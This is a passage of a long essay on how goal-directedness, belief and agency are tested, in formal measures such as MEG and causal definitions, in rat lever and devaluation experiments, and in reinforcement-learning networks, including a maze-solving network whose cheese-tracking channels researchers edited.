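In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) proposed a score to replace the choice between two kinds of description. Their score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is based on Dennett's intentional stance.

In their example, a mouse stands in the middle of a row of three cells. It sees cheese on the left or the right, each equally often, and moves towards it with probability 0.8. Suppose that getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. To find the score, we first need to know what behaviour this goal predicts. A mouse with the goal might be good or bad at achieving it, so MacDermott and his colleagues consider every level of success a mouse could have. For each level they take the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that reaches it and is otherwise as random as possible, so as to assume nothing further about the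 mouse. In simple cases such as this one, these policies have the form

π′(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

where s is what the mouse sees, d is its move, E[U | d, s] is the average value of that move, and the sum runs over all possible moves d′. At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it takes the best move more and more reliably. The score of the mouse's actual policy π is

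MEG_U(π) = max over π′ of E_π[ Σ ( log π′(D | Pa_D) − log(1/|dom(D)|) ) ].

Here D is a decision, Pa_D is what the decision can depend on, |dom(D)| is the number of options, and the sum runs over all decisions. We pick the π′ that best predicts what the mouse does and measure how much better it predicts than a random guess. The best π′ also goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. Its average log probability is −0.50 and a random guess gets −0.69, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese gets the maximum, 0.69.

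The score is zero for any goal the system can't affect, and rescaling the values doesn't change it. In a larger grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score falls towards zero as the policy becomes more random. It also fell from 37.8 to 18.9 when they widened the target from one square to four, because reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it.

MEG compares the goal only with chance, not with a rival device. In the invented example, if a wind-up toy always goes right, the food is always six cells to its right, and the toy has just enough time to get there, it earns the maximum score of 6 × log 4, or 8.3. An agent that wants the food would earn the same score. The mouse's row avoids this problem because the cheese changes sides, so a toy that always went right would find it half the time and score zero.

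A system's score also depends on what is measured. Any system that behaves in a fixed way is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions, so MacDermott and his colleagues say that scoring a language model against the text it outputs would be uninformative. Others have scored language models against assigned tasks. If nobody measures what a system really aims at, its score may be misleadingly low. MacDermott and his colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for goals, not as proof that a system has none.

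MEG ascribes a goal, which its inventors explicitly treat as a hypothetical mental state, but it does not ascribe beliefs separately. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG treats reliably avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as reliably reaching it. The score is the same whether the mouse dislikes cheese or wants cheese but is always wrong about which side it is on.

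### Changing what actions do

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) had earlier proposed a test based on interventions, such as moving the food. They define an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that fits a pipe perfectly blocks the water very well, but it would not adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. They object that a test like the one in *Agents and Devices*, which looks only at what a system actually does, might wrongly count the rock as an agent.

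Their mouse stands on ice. It ends up on the side it chose with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.70,

so it should go right. If an experimenter changes q to 0.1, the chance falls to 0.30 and the mouse should go left. The same happens if she changes p to 0.25 and leaves the cheese where it was, because the mouse will then usually slip to the side it didn't choose.

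To make this into a definition, Kenton and colleagues distinguish each variable from its mechanism, the rule that determines how it depends on others. Let D be the mouse's choice and D̃ its decision rule, and let X be its position and X̃ the rule linking choice to position, which here is the slipperiness of the ice. The decision rule depends on the ice if, with all other mechanisms fixed,

P(D̃ | do(X̃ = x)) ≠ P(D̃ | do(X̃ = x′))

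for some settings x and x′, where "do" means that the experimenter imposes the setting. She can then find the goal by cutting links. If she makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position mattered to it only as a means. It responds to where the cheese is likely to be even though getting the cheese has no further effects in the model, so cheese is the goal. Finally, the response must disappear if the choice no longer affects anything. This shows that the mouse was adapting because of what its choice would bring about.

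The mouse must have a chance to learn about each change, for instance over many trials. So anyone using the test ascribes a goal to the system and assumes it can learn, without specifying what it believes. Kenton and his colleagues put "expects" and "knew" in quotation marks.

On this definition a thermostat isn't an agent, since it would not adapt if someone replaced the heater with a cooler. The thermostat together with the process that created it does count, because designers who knew about the cooler would have built it differently. The process of training a network by reward also counts as an agent, but the trained network generally doesn't, because its policy is fixed. It seems to follow that the Go network isn't an agent either, since it would go on collecting territory even if the rules changed so that the player with less territory won. But a network with fixed weights might still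 count if it kept a record of earlier trials and acted differently once the ice had changed.

The choices of a system that adapts well enough can reveal a good deal about its world. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) describes an algorithm that compares an optimal policy's choices under different mixtures of two conditions, finds the mixture at which the choice switches, and uses this to infer how causes and effects are connected. The mouse's choice, for example, switches at p = 0.5. The mouse's pattern of choices contains that information, but a state inside the mouse may or may not carry it.

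MacDermott and colleagues object that Kenton and his colleagues never say what makes something a mechanism. One can draw the same mouse with or without mechanism variables, and the procedure finds an agent only if they are included. Its verdict is also all or nothing. MacDermott and colleagues admit that their own measure, MEG, can give two almost identical policies very different scores if one different early move takes them to different parts of the grid, and that interventions might fix this.

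More recent papers disagree about whether an agent needs something like a mental state. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts Kenton's definition and calls it functional, meaning that it concerns what a system does and not what it experiences. By contrast, *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) requires an agent to keep and update a representation of its environment that influences its decisions. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) also requires more, holding that a system lacking any one of five elements, including a "standing intent", is not an agent, however capable it is.

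*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) calls it circular to infer agency from outward behaviour alone, because behaviour then becomes the criterion for agency. Block's conversation machine raised much the same problem. The problem is less serious if a high score on a formal test is only evidence of agency.

### If everything can be an agent

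In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) treat the intentional stance as a perspective that an observer can choose to take on any system. They ask what it means to treat a thermostat as if it were an agent, and leave open whether being a true agent requires something more.

In one framework, an observer knows what a policy π, which takes in sensor values and outputs actions, would do in every situation. The observer imagines an environment ε that responds to the actions with sensor values and a hidden signal, ⊤ for success or ⊥ for no success. If no other policy has a better chance of getting ⊤ at least once, π is optimal for ε. The observer may then say that the system believes its world works like ε and is trying to succeed in it. The framework therefore ascribes beliefs as well as goals, and the beliefs can be false because the real world may be quite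 different from ε.

A formal test for agents doesn't allow an observer to settle on one belief and one goal. Suppose that a system's first step succeeds nine times out of ten, but the system can't tell whether it succeeded. After a success, action A would bring a second one, and after a failure, only action B would bring a first. The system needs only one success, so its best policy is always to choose B. An observer would predict the same behaviour whether she said that the system believes it failed, or that it believes it probably succeeded and doesn't care about succeeding again.

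McGregor and colleagues also proved that a policy is the only optimal one for some environment if and only if it is deterministic, meaning that it always does the same thing after the same history. Every deterministic policy qualifies because we can imagine a world in which any departure from it permanently removes the chance of success. For the wind-up toy, this is a world in which going right is the only rational thing to do, so an observer may say that the toy believes it is in such a world and acts accordingly. The same reasoning applies to the thermostat. Systems that behave randomly also have at least a trivial interpretation, such as one in which nothing they do affects their success.

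In *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor, timorl and Virgo doubt that a test like the one in *Agents and Devices* can tell agents and non-agents apart, even in principle. The test assumes that there are already well-defined classes of agents and non-agents to compare. But if being an agent means behaving optimally for some goal, everything deterministic counts as an agent, and no behaviour is unique to agents. Looking at internal states may not help either. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022), which reads a machine's internal states as beliefs, notes that even a machine with no outputs can have a consistent interpretation in which its states influence the world.

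The theorem rules out any test that checks only whether some goal fits the behaviour. Orseau and colleagues accept that every physical system has both kinds of description and ask which is better. The toy's strange belief has to specify everything the toy does, so it is no simpler than the rule "go right". McGregor and colleagues suspect that explaining a real agent this way will rarely if ever be useful, but they say their framework can't yet rank ascriptions.

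Ranking descriptions by simplicity again makes the result depend on who is doing the explaining. Suppose that the observer's list of devices contains every possible computer program, with shorter programs weighted more heavily. Some of these programs contain a planner and a goal, so they can do whatever an agent would do. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device then adds at most a fixed length to the description, roughly the length of the planner. However long the observer watches, the evidence for an agent can't exceed that limit. They suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, but then almost everything may look like an agent, because the time agents spend planning isn't penalised. Their remedy is to penalise complicated goals more heavily, for example by changing the weight of a goal that takes ℓ bits to describe from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. The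 line between agents and devices then depends partly on a number that the observer has chosen.

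## A rat at a lever: how intention is tested in animals

The mouse on ice is imaginary, but psychologists were changing the results of real animals' actions long before Kenton and colleagues wrote their definition. The usual subject is a hungry rat in a box with a lever. Pressing the lever drops a food pellet into a tray, and after some practice the rat presses briskly. We would naturally say that the rat wants the food and believes that pressing the lever will bring it.

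Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist who in the 1890s timed cats as they learned to escape from boxes, explained learned behavior without appealing to wants or beliefs. According to his law of effect, a satisfying result strengthens the connection between a situation and what the animal did there. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, explains that on this theory the food strengthens the connection but isn't part of what the animal learns. On this theory, the rat presses because the sight of the lever now triggers pressing, and it would do so even if it had no idea that food would follow.

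Both explanations predict that a trained rat will press the lever, so more watching won't show which is right. An experimenter has to change something that would affect how a rat behaves if it has a belief and a desire, but not if it has only a connection.

### Spoiling the food

The psychologist Edward Tolman came close to testing intention in rats. Rats in his laboratory ran through a maze nine times to a box of bran mash. On the tenth run they found sunflower seeds, which they like less, and on the eleventh they ran more slowly. They seem to have expected mash. But a follower of Thorndike can say that the poor reward on the tenth run weakened the connection between the maze and running, as the law of effect predicts. To rule this out, an experimenter has to make the food less valuable to the rat without the rat ever getting the worse food by running or pressing a lever.

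Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson managed this in 1981, with a procedure now called outcome devaluation:

1. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sucrose pellets.
2. Away from the lever, the rats ate some of the pellets and then had an injection of lithium chloride, which makes a rat feel ill. After several rounds of this they were very reluctant to eat the pellets. Rats in a comparison group had pellets and injections too, but at separate times, so they went on eating the pellets.
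3. Both groups went back to the lever, which now delivered nothing.

The experiment depends on the last step, testing the rats without pellets. If the lever had still delivered them, a rat that had gone off the pellets would have pressed less after getting something nasty, as Thorndike's law predicts. Without pellets, pressing had the same results for both groups, food during training and nothing during the test. If the food had only strengthened a connection, both groups should have pressed equally often. The rats that had gone off the pellets pressed less. They had apparently combined two things they learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings these pellets and that these pellets are horrible.

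In 1985, Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla tested whether the treatment had simply made rats less active in general. Each of their rats could earn two foods, sugar solution and pellets, one by pressing a lever and the other by pulling a chain. After one food was paired with illness, the rats did less of the action that had earned it but kept up the other. A sluggish or frightened rat would have done less of both. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson later found the same pattern without making the rats ill. They let rats drink freely from one of two solutions, salty or lemon-flavoured, for an hour before the test, and the rats then pressed less on the lever that had earned that flavour.

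These results also show that the rats had learned which food each action brought, not just that both actions were worth doing. However, Blaisdell reports that in most cases the rats have to taste the food again after the treatment before their pressing changes, and that early experiments failed because the rats had no chance to do so.

### Pressing out of habit

In 1982 Adams let some rats earn 100 pellets by pressing a lever and others earn 500, then made the pellets unpleasant to them. This devaluation reduced pressing in the rats that had earned 100. The rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as their comparison group, even though they would no longer eat the pellets.

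Psychologists say the rats with less training were under goal-directed control, meaning that their behaviour changes when the value of the outcome changes or when the behaviour's link to the outcome changes. The rats with more training had a habit, a response that the situation triggers regardless of the outcome's current value. People show both kinds of control too. Someone who moved an armchair last week may still, out of habit, cross the room to sit where it used to be.

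Before the test, an onlooker could have predicted either group's behaviour equally well by saying that the rats wanted pellets. This was true of one group and, if the standard reading is right, false of the other. It can also stop being true of a single rat with practice, so the experiment tests what causes a particular behaviour, not which animals have minds.

Dickinson argued in 1985 that lever pressing becomes a habit when a rat stops experiencing a link between how often it presses and how much food it gets, not simply because it has pressed many times. A rat that has practised for weeks presses at a steady rate, so it no longer sees what happens when it presses more or less. An experimenter can weaken the link early in training by making a new pellet available about once a minute and delivering it at the next press. A rat that presses twenty times a minute then gets hardly more food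 than one that presses ten times, and such a schedule encourages habits even after limited training.

Researchers disagree about how reliably long practice produces habits. Rescorla and Colwill (1985), in *Instrumental responding remains sensitive to reinforcer devaluation after extensive training*, reported the opposite of what Adams had found. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that pressed a lever for alcohol still pressed less after drinking their fill of it, even with at least 100 training sessions behind them, although individual rats varied. The evidence that practice produces habits is weaker still in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (2018) describes five failed attempts to produce habits experimentally. Some were attempts to repeat the one study in which overtraining had seemed to work, where people pressed keys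 for M&Ms or Fritos in one session or in six sessions over three days. These failures count against a simple rule about practice but not against the test, since researchers used it to find out that the behaviour was still goal-directed.

The usual interpretation is that the difference lies inside the animal. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (2021) describes actions as behaviour performed with a representation of the goal in memory, and habits as behaviour performed without one. Brain studies give this some support. According to Blaisdell, goal-directed learning in mammals depends on parts of the cortex, while habit learning can take place in several other regions, including the striatum, deeper in the brain. This suggests that the pressing test detects a real difference in how the behaviour comes about, though it doesn't show that the rat represents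 the pellet.

### Breaking the link between press and food

Devaluation tests whether the rat's behaviour depends on what it wants, but it is weaker evidence about what the rat believes. A lever that has often been near food may itself become attractive, and then become less attractive when the food does, even if the rat has no idea that pressing the lever causes anything.

So experimenters also change what pressing achieves. A simple measure of how much difference a press makes is

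ΔP = P(food | press) − P(food | no press).

In an invented example, a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in any second in which it presses the lever and no chance in any other second, so ΔP, the difference between the two probabilities, is 0.05. The experimenter starts giving free pellets, with a 5% chance in each second without a press, and ΔP falls to zero. Food still follows a press as often as before, so a theory on which each rewarded press strengthens the connection does not predict that the rat will slow down. But a rat that has learned that pressing makes no difference can stop pressing and save effort.

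Rats do slow down when food also comes free, but this might be because they are less hungry or busy eating. To test this, Colwill and Rescorla again used a lever and a chain that earned different foods. When one of the foods also came free, the rats did less of the action that earned it and went on with the other as before. In a similar experiment by Balleine and Dickinson, free food reduced both actions, but the action that earned the same food fell significantly more.

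In a harsher arrangement, called an omission schedule, the response cancels the food. In 1979 Peter Holland sounded a tone before giving rats food, and withheld the food whenever a rat went to the tray during the tone. The rats still learned to approach the tray during the tone, and so lost food. Blaisdell classes this approach as a Pavlovian response, like the salivating of Pavlov's dogs, although it looks purposeful. The tone signals food, and the signal draws the rat to the tray even when going there means losing the food.

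### Two criteria and a runaway food bowl

Cecilia Heyes and Dickinson drew a general rule from these experiments in "The Intentionality of Animal Action" (1990). They held that explaining an animal's behaviour as intentional requires evidence that it comes from a belief and a desire that together make it rational. As restated in *GOALIATH* (2021), a theory of goal-directed behaviour, the animal must show that it knows how its behaviour is related to the outcome (the belief criterion) and that it wants the outcome (the desire criterion). Adams's rats with 500 pellets fail the desire criterion, and Holland's rats fail the belief criterion.

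Heyes and Dickinson's best-known example is an experiment that Wayne Hershberger published in 1986. He put chicks in front of a food bowl that moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as far. If a chick walked 10 centimetres towards the bowl, the bowl retreated 20. A chick one metre from the bowl could reach it by walking a metre away, because the bowl would follow by two metres. The chicks kept chasing the bowl. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that a chick's approach to food doesn't warrant the obvious explanation, that the chick wants the food and believes it is over there.

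The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff raised the general objection in 1995 that no experiment tests a belief on its own. If an animal's behaviour doesn't change when it should, the animal may lack the belief, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. Heyes and Dickinson agreed in their reply, *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (1995), published in the same issue of the journal, and gave an example from their own field. A researcher might make rats thirsty instead of hungry, expecting them to work harder for sugar water, see no change and wrongly conclude that their pressing isn't intentional. Thirst does change the rats' pressing, but only if they have already tried the sugar water and food pellets while thirsty. Until then, they haven't learned what each is worth to a thirsty rat.

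Allen and Bekoff also argued that the chicks may have kept believing that approaching food works, because they got food about 30% of the time. In reply, Heyes and Dickinson described a pigeon that had learned that a small visual signal came before food, and pecked at the signal. Under an omission schedule, each peck then began to cancel the food. The pecking died away because food no longer followed the signal. With no pecks to cancel it, the food came back, and so did the pecking. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials. If it had pecked because it believed that pecking brings food, getting food without pecking should have weakened that belief, but it made the pigeon start pecking again.

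This answer works well for the pigeon but less clearly for the chicks, which may have failed for another reason. In nature, food never comes closer when a chick walks away from it, so a chick might have a belief about approaching food that a short experiment can't change. But a belief that no evidence changes is very hard to distinguish from a reflex, so anyone who defends the chick this way needs to say what would show that it lacks the belief. Heyes and Dickinson argued that, because people readily see purposes even in sunflowers turning to the sun, anyone who takes animal beliefs seriously has to specify when such explanations are unacceptable.

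Another disagreement was about behaviour that a mental state causes but doesn't make sensible. Someone may blush because she believes that everyone is looking at her, though blushing is not a means to anything she wants, and we can ask her what she believes. Allen and Bekoff suggested that an animal's response could also reveal a belief without passing the tests. Heyes and Dickinson asked how anyone would distinguish such a response in an animal from one whose cause has no content.

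They also explained why the tests have to be so unnatural. Evolution gives animals reflexes that suit their usual surroundings, where a reflex and a reasoned action therefore look alike. A blind reflex steers a moth into a flame, for example, though the moth appears to be seeking it. An experimenter can tell the two apart by arranging something that the animal's ancestors never met, such as food that moves away as the animal approaches.

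The method therefore draws on both interpretivism and representationalism. The lever experiments use only behavioural evidence, without examining the rat's brain, to find out what caused the behaviour. Thousands of eager presses don't help if both candidate causes would have produced them. A few minutes at a lever that delivers nothing can be more informative, because the rat would behave differently depending on which cause is at work.

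The tests can rule out only the rival explanations that somebody has thought of. A short program could pass both tests by storing two numbers, one for how much food a press adds and one for what the food is currently worth, and pressing when their product is high enough. Some people will say that such a program has a very simple belief and desire, and others will say that these words overstate what it has. *GOALIATH* suggests that even Heyes and Dickinson's definition may include some unnecessary theory. The question now matters in practice because researchers run similar tests on artificial learners.

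### Does belief need language?

Some philosophers would say that no experiment with levers could show that a rat believes anything. The dispute often starts from an example by the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, and it rears up against the oak and barks into the branches. Malcolm thought it quite right to say that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak.

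Davidson, whose theory of action requires beliefs and pro attitudes, disagreed in "Rational Animals" (1982). The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds* divides his case into an intensionality test, an argument from holism and a main argument. The intensionality test concerns how a believer thinks of the thing a belief is about. Suppose a dog seems to think that a cat went up an oak, which is also the oldest tree in sight. Does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? A person can believe one without believing the other, and what she says will usually show this, but Davidson saw no way to tell in the dog's case.

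The argument from holism is that beliefs come in large networks. To think of something as a tree, the dog would need many other beliefs about trees, such as that they grow, need water and can burn. There is no fixed list of required beliefs, but without a good number of them there seems no reason to say that the dog's belief is about a tree.

Neither argument rules out beliefs in all animals, as Davidson recognised. His main argument aims to rule them out with two premises: a creature can have beliefs only if it has the concept of belief, and it can have that concept only if it has language. This makes language necessary for belief, but not sufficient. He supported the first premise with an example of surprise. If a man thinks there is a coin in his pocket and finds the pocket empty, he is surprised because he realises that his belief was false, so he must have a belief about a belief. For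 the second premise, Davidson said that the contrast between what someone believes and what is so comes from communication, in which two speakers compare their responses to a world they share. He admitted that he could not prove this was its only source. He also saw no harm in explaining a dog's behaviour by beliefs, just as someone with no better explanation might say that a heat-seeking missile wants to destroy an aeroplane.

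The lever experiments partly meet the intensionality test. The rats that lost interest in only one of two actions distinguished the sugar solution from the pellets, so they were not just expecting "food". Further tests could show whether a rat responds to the lever's shape or its position. Such tests will never produce a sentence that states exactly what the rat believes, but a belief may draw fewer distinctions than our sentences do.

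In *Making sense of animals*, Hurley accepts some holism but denies that it must extend to everything. She argues that an animal can occupy an "island" of practical rationality, with reasons for acting that are bound to one context, such as a particular social situation. In that context it may make mistakes and combine its reasons in several ways, yet be unable to use the same information elsewhere. On this view, the rat can have a reason to press the lever even if it has no general idea of machines or causes.

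Davidson's first premise is the easiest to doubt. Two-year-olds look for a toy where they last saw it, and search elsewhere when it isn't there, well before they can explain that somebody has a false belief. Tolman's rats changed their pace after finding the wrong food. Davidson could reply that the children and rats change their behaviour without thinking "I was wrong", but it is not clear why correcting a belief should require a second belief about the first.

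The dog at the oak is a poor example for either side. Bennett (1990), in *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, argues that nobody can interpret a single episode, and that we need to study whole classes of situations in which an animal behaves the same way. The dog might bark at any tree near where it lost a cat. Bennett (1991), in *How to read minds in behavior*, adds that behaviour shows what an animal wants only if we know what it thinks, and shows what it thinks only if we know what it wants. A dog that wants to catch the cat and thinks it is in the oak will bark there, but so will a dog that knows the cat has gone and likes barking at oaks. The rat experiments deal with this by changing one thing at a time. Illness changes how much the rat wants the food but not what it has learned about the lever, while free food mainly changes what pressing achieves.

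### The wasp that checked its burrow

A story about a digger wasp has persuaded many people that insects are automata. Dennett and the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter made it famous. The female brings a paralysed cricket to her burrow as food for her young, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect the burrow, and comes out to drag the cricket inside. If an observer moves the cricket a few centimetres while she is inside, she brings it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. In the usual version, this can go on indefinitely, so her inspection, which looked like a sensible precaution, is a fixed routine. One observer is supposed to have moved the cricket forty times.

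In 2013, Fred Keijzer traced the story of the digger wasp that endlessly repeats its checks to its sources. The French naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre reported the repetition in 1879, but he also described wasps from another colony that stopped checking after two or three rounds and took the cricket straight in. Later observers also got mixed results. Endless repetition was never the normal behaviour of digger wasps, but the story spread widely despite the weak evidence for it.

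Even forty repetitions would be weaker evidence that the wasp is an automaton than the story suggests, because moving the cricket doesn't make an inspection any less useful. Something could have got into the burrow while the wasp was fetching the cricket back, so a wasp that cared about the state of her burrow might also look again. To find out whether the wasp is an automaton, an observer would have to make the inspection pointless, give her a chance to learn that it was, and see whether she stopped.

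## Networks trained by reward: a maze solver and a puzzle player

Researchers can choose every reward in an artificial network's training, record every activation inside it, and change a single activation to see what happens. They can't do all this with a rat or a wasp. If anything like a belief or a desire develops in a network, they have a good chance of finding it.

Training by reward is usually called reinforcement learning. At each step, the learner receives a description of the current state, outputs an action, and then receives a reward and the next state. Its task is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over a whole episode, such as one game. An action can therefore be worth taking even if it earns no immediate reward.

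### Storing values and searching ahead

In an invented game, a player enters a room containing a coin and a key. Taking the coin earns 1 point and ends the game. Taking the key earns nothing, but it lets the player open a chest, which earns 10 points and ends the game.

A common method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, it corrects the estimate by some fraction of the error

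R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the action that currently looks best there, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for a little less. Suppose all estimates start at zero, γ is 0.9 and each correction is half the error. In the first game the learner happens to take the key and open the chest. The error for opening the chest is 10, so that estimate rises to 5, while the estimate for taking the key stays at zero. In the second game, taking the key leads to a state with an estimated value of 5. The error is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and the estimate for the key rises to 2.25. The estimate for the coin can never exceed 1, so the key now looks better.

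This learner is model-free, so it stores a high value for taking the key but no record of what taking it leads to. A model-based learner also stores which state follows each action. R-Max, for example, keeps one table of expected next states and another of rewards. It uses them to evaluate every sequence of actions up to a fixed length, then takes the first action of the best sequence.

The two learners would behave differently in a version of the devaluation experiment. If both learned elsewhere that chests are now empty, the model-based learner could update its table of rewards and take the coin in the next game. The Q-learner would keep taking the key until enough games with empty chests had lowered its estimates. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* accordingly matches goal-directed control with some forms of model-based learning, and habit with some forms of model-free learning.

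### Dretske's theory and an image classifier

The American philosopher Fred Dretske held that an action is behaviour governed by thought, and that thought comes to govern behaviour through learning. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, illustrates the theory with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. Its behaviour meets three conditions:

- The bird has an internal state that is correlated with red pellets being in view.
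- It learns to peck when it is in that state.
- It learns this partly because the state is correlated with red pellets.

For Dretske, the state then represents red pellets, and being in it amounts to believing that they are there. The third condition is meant to ensure that the content of the belief matters. If the state had not correlated with the presence of pellets, pecking would not have been rewarded and the bird would not have learned to peck.

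Dretske's agents therefore have beliefs, though very simple ones. Butlin objects that the theory also makes an agent of AlexNet, a neural network from 2012 trained on labelled images to sort pictures into 1,000 categories. Some pattern of activations came to correlate with pictures of pandas, and training made that pattern produce the label "panda" because of the correlation. AlexNet thus meets all three conditions, but it doesn't seem to be pursuing anything. It has a function, but so does a heart, which is not an agent.

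Butlin's remedy is to require that an agent's outputs come from a learning process that is sensitive to instrumental value. Such a process uses information about how outputs affect later inputs, and it promotes some form of feedback, such as reward, over whole episodes. DQN, a network that learned Atari video games by a version of Q-learning, qualifies because it learned to press buttons for their later effects. AlexNet, which labels pictures, doesn't qualify because its label for one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

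On Butlin's view, even a capable chess program is not an agent if it only searches ahead using rules its programmers supplied, because it has learned nothing. But he counts some simple learners as agents even though they don't represent what their actions lead to. A program using Monte Carlo control, for example, plays many complete games and averages the total reward that followed each action in each state. Butlin says his account of goals doesn't describe what it is for a person to have a goal in mind, so his minimal agents need no beliefs or desires.

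Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, also argued that agents must learn, but for a different reason, which is that an agent must control what it does and gains that control by learning how the world responds. In his example, a program defends a line against an attacker who shows an arrow before each move. The program starts with no information about what the arrows mean and gradually learns which way to go. Räz says the program has a rudimentary degree of agency, but that it does not represent reasons or intentions.

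### Training history or present structure?

Suppose engineers record every move of a network that learned a game by reward, then train a second network on these records as labelled examples, so that it learns to make the same moves. Butlin says the original is an agent and the copycat is not, because the copycat's training was never sensitive to what its moves led to. He also says the original remains an agent after its engineers freeze its weights, even though it can no longer learn. His test therefore concerns training history. Kenton and colleagues would generally deny that the frozen network is an agent, since its policy doesn't adapt.

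If the copycat happened to end up with exactly the same weights as the original, no test of their behavior or internal workings could tell the two networks apart, yet only one of them would be an agent. Butlin accepts a similar conclusion about "swampman", a perfect replica of an adult human that forms by chance in a swamp. He thinks it would not immediately be an agent.

He has two main reasons for accepting this. First, he thinks that if we looked only at what happens just before an output, we would struggle to distinguish DQN from AlexNet, because neither does much reasoning at that point. Second, history can explain why something has a right and wrong way to behave. Hearts exist because pumping helped earlier animals, so a heart that stops pumping is malfunctioning. Similarly, if gaining reward shaped a network's moves, a move that throws away reward is a failure.

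These are good reasons to look at a network's history when asking why it behaves as it does, or what counts as failure for it. They help less in deciding whether it has a belief now. A theorist who thinks, as Dretske did, that a state gets its content from its past can say that the original has beliefs and the copycat has none. Anyone else would expect two identical networks to have the same beliefs.

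Butlin denies that a language model trained only to predict the next word is an agent, because its predictions during training didn't affect what text it received next. He mentions that developers train some of these models further by reward, but doesn't say whether this changes his verdict. By his own test it might, since rewarding a whole reply can make the model more likely to produce a word because of what followed it.

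### Searching ahead as acting for reasons

In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) argues that reward learners meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those which use a model of the environment to search forward are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. According to Dung, the argument is that such a system represents facts that count in favour of an action, given its goals, and acts on them. In the invented game, the fact that the key opens the chest counts in favour of taking the key. R-Max stores that fact in a table and uses it to choose, whereas the Q-learner stores only a number for taking the key.

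This resembles Davidson's primary reason, with the table of next states playing the role of belief and the table of rewards that of the pro attitude. Dung replies that it amounts only to goal-directed control. Brains also calculate the outcomes of possible movements in ways that the person can neither reflect on nor experience, and he doesn't want to count all behaviour that results from these calculations as intentional action. He thinks the reasons must belong to the system as a whole. He proposes that having beliefs and being able to reflect on one's reasons, and endorse or revise them, is enough for intentional agency, and leaves open whether something less would be enough. If reflection were necessary, toddlers and rats would probably not be intentional agents, which is a serious drawback of excluding R-Max on that ground.

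R-Max is an easy case because its programmers built in the tables and the search. With a neural network, researchers have to find out what training produced.

### A maze solver with an editable target

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network with 3.5 million weights that other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. Reaching the cheese earned 10 points. In training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5 by 5 block of squares in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner instead.

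Mini and colleagues looked at about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict where it would go 82.4% of the time from three distances, such as the number of steps from that square to the cheese. The mouse also seemed more likely to go to the cheese when the straight-line distance to it was short, though only the number of steps should matter, since the mouse has to walk around the walls.

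Mini and colleagues then examined the network's activations. About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations laid out roughly like the maze. In 11 of them, the activations were high wherever the cheese was. To test whether these channels affected the network's moves, they ran the network on another maze and copied the activations of the 11 channels into its run on the original maze. This changed the most likely move at the parting square in 40% of cases when the cheese was in different places in the two mazes, and in 11% when it was in the same place.

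They could also redirect the mouse by raising one activation out of 32,768, which often sent it towards the matching part of the maze even though there was no cheese there. This worked better for some places than others. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the average probability of each correct step towards the chosen square was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At a constant 0.695 per step, the mouse would complete a direct ten-step route without a wrong move less than 3% of the time. Moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have other ways of tracking the cheese.

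Most of the evidence suggests that the channels Mini and colleagues call goal representations are closer to beliefs. They carry information about where the cheese is, which can be wrong, and they help steer the mouse. But "belief" may be too strong, since the network computes the activations from scratch for each picture of the maze, which makes them more like perception.

If the channels held a desire for cheese, strengthening them should make the mouse more eager for it. To test something like this, the researchers took the network's activations for a maze with cheese and subtracted those for the same maze without it, calling the difference the cheese vector. Subtracting this vector from the network's activations made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it did not produce a similar increase. Subtracting it usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. The subtraction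 also worked in a different maze only if the cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, whereas a weaker desire for cheese should affect the mouse's behavior wherever the cheese is.

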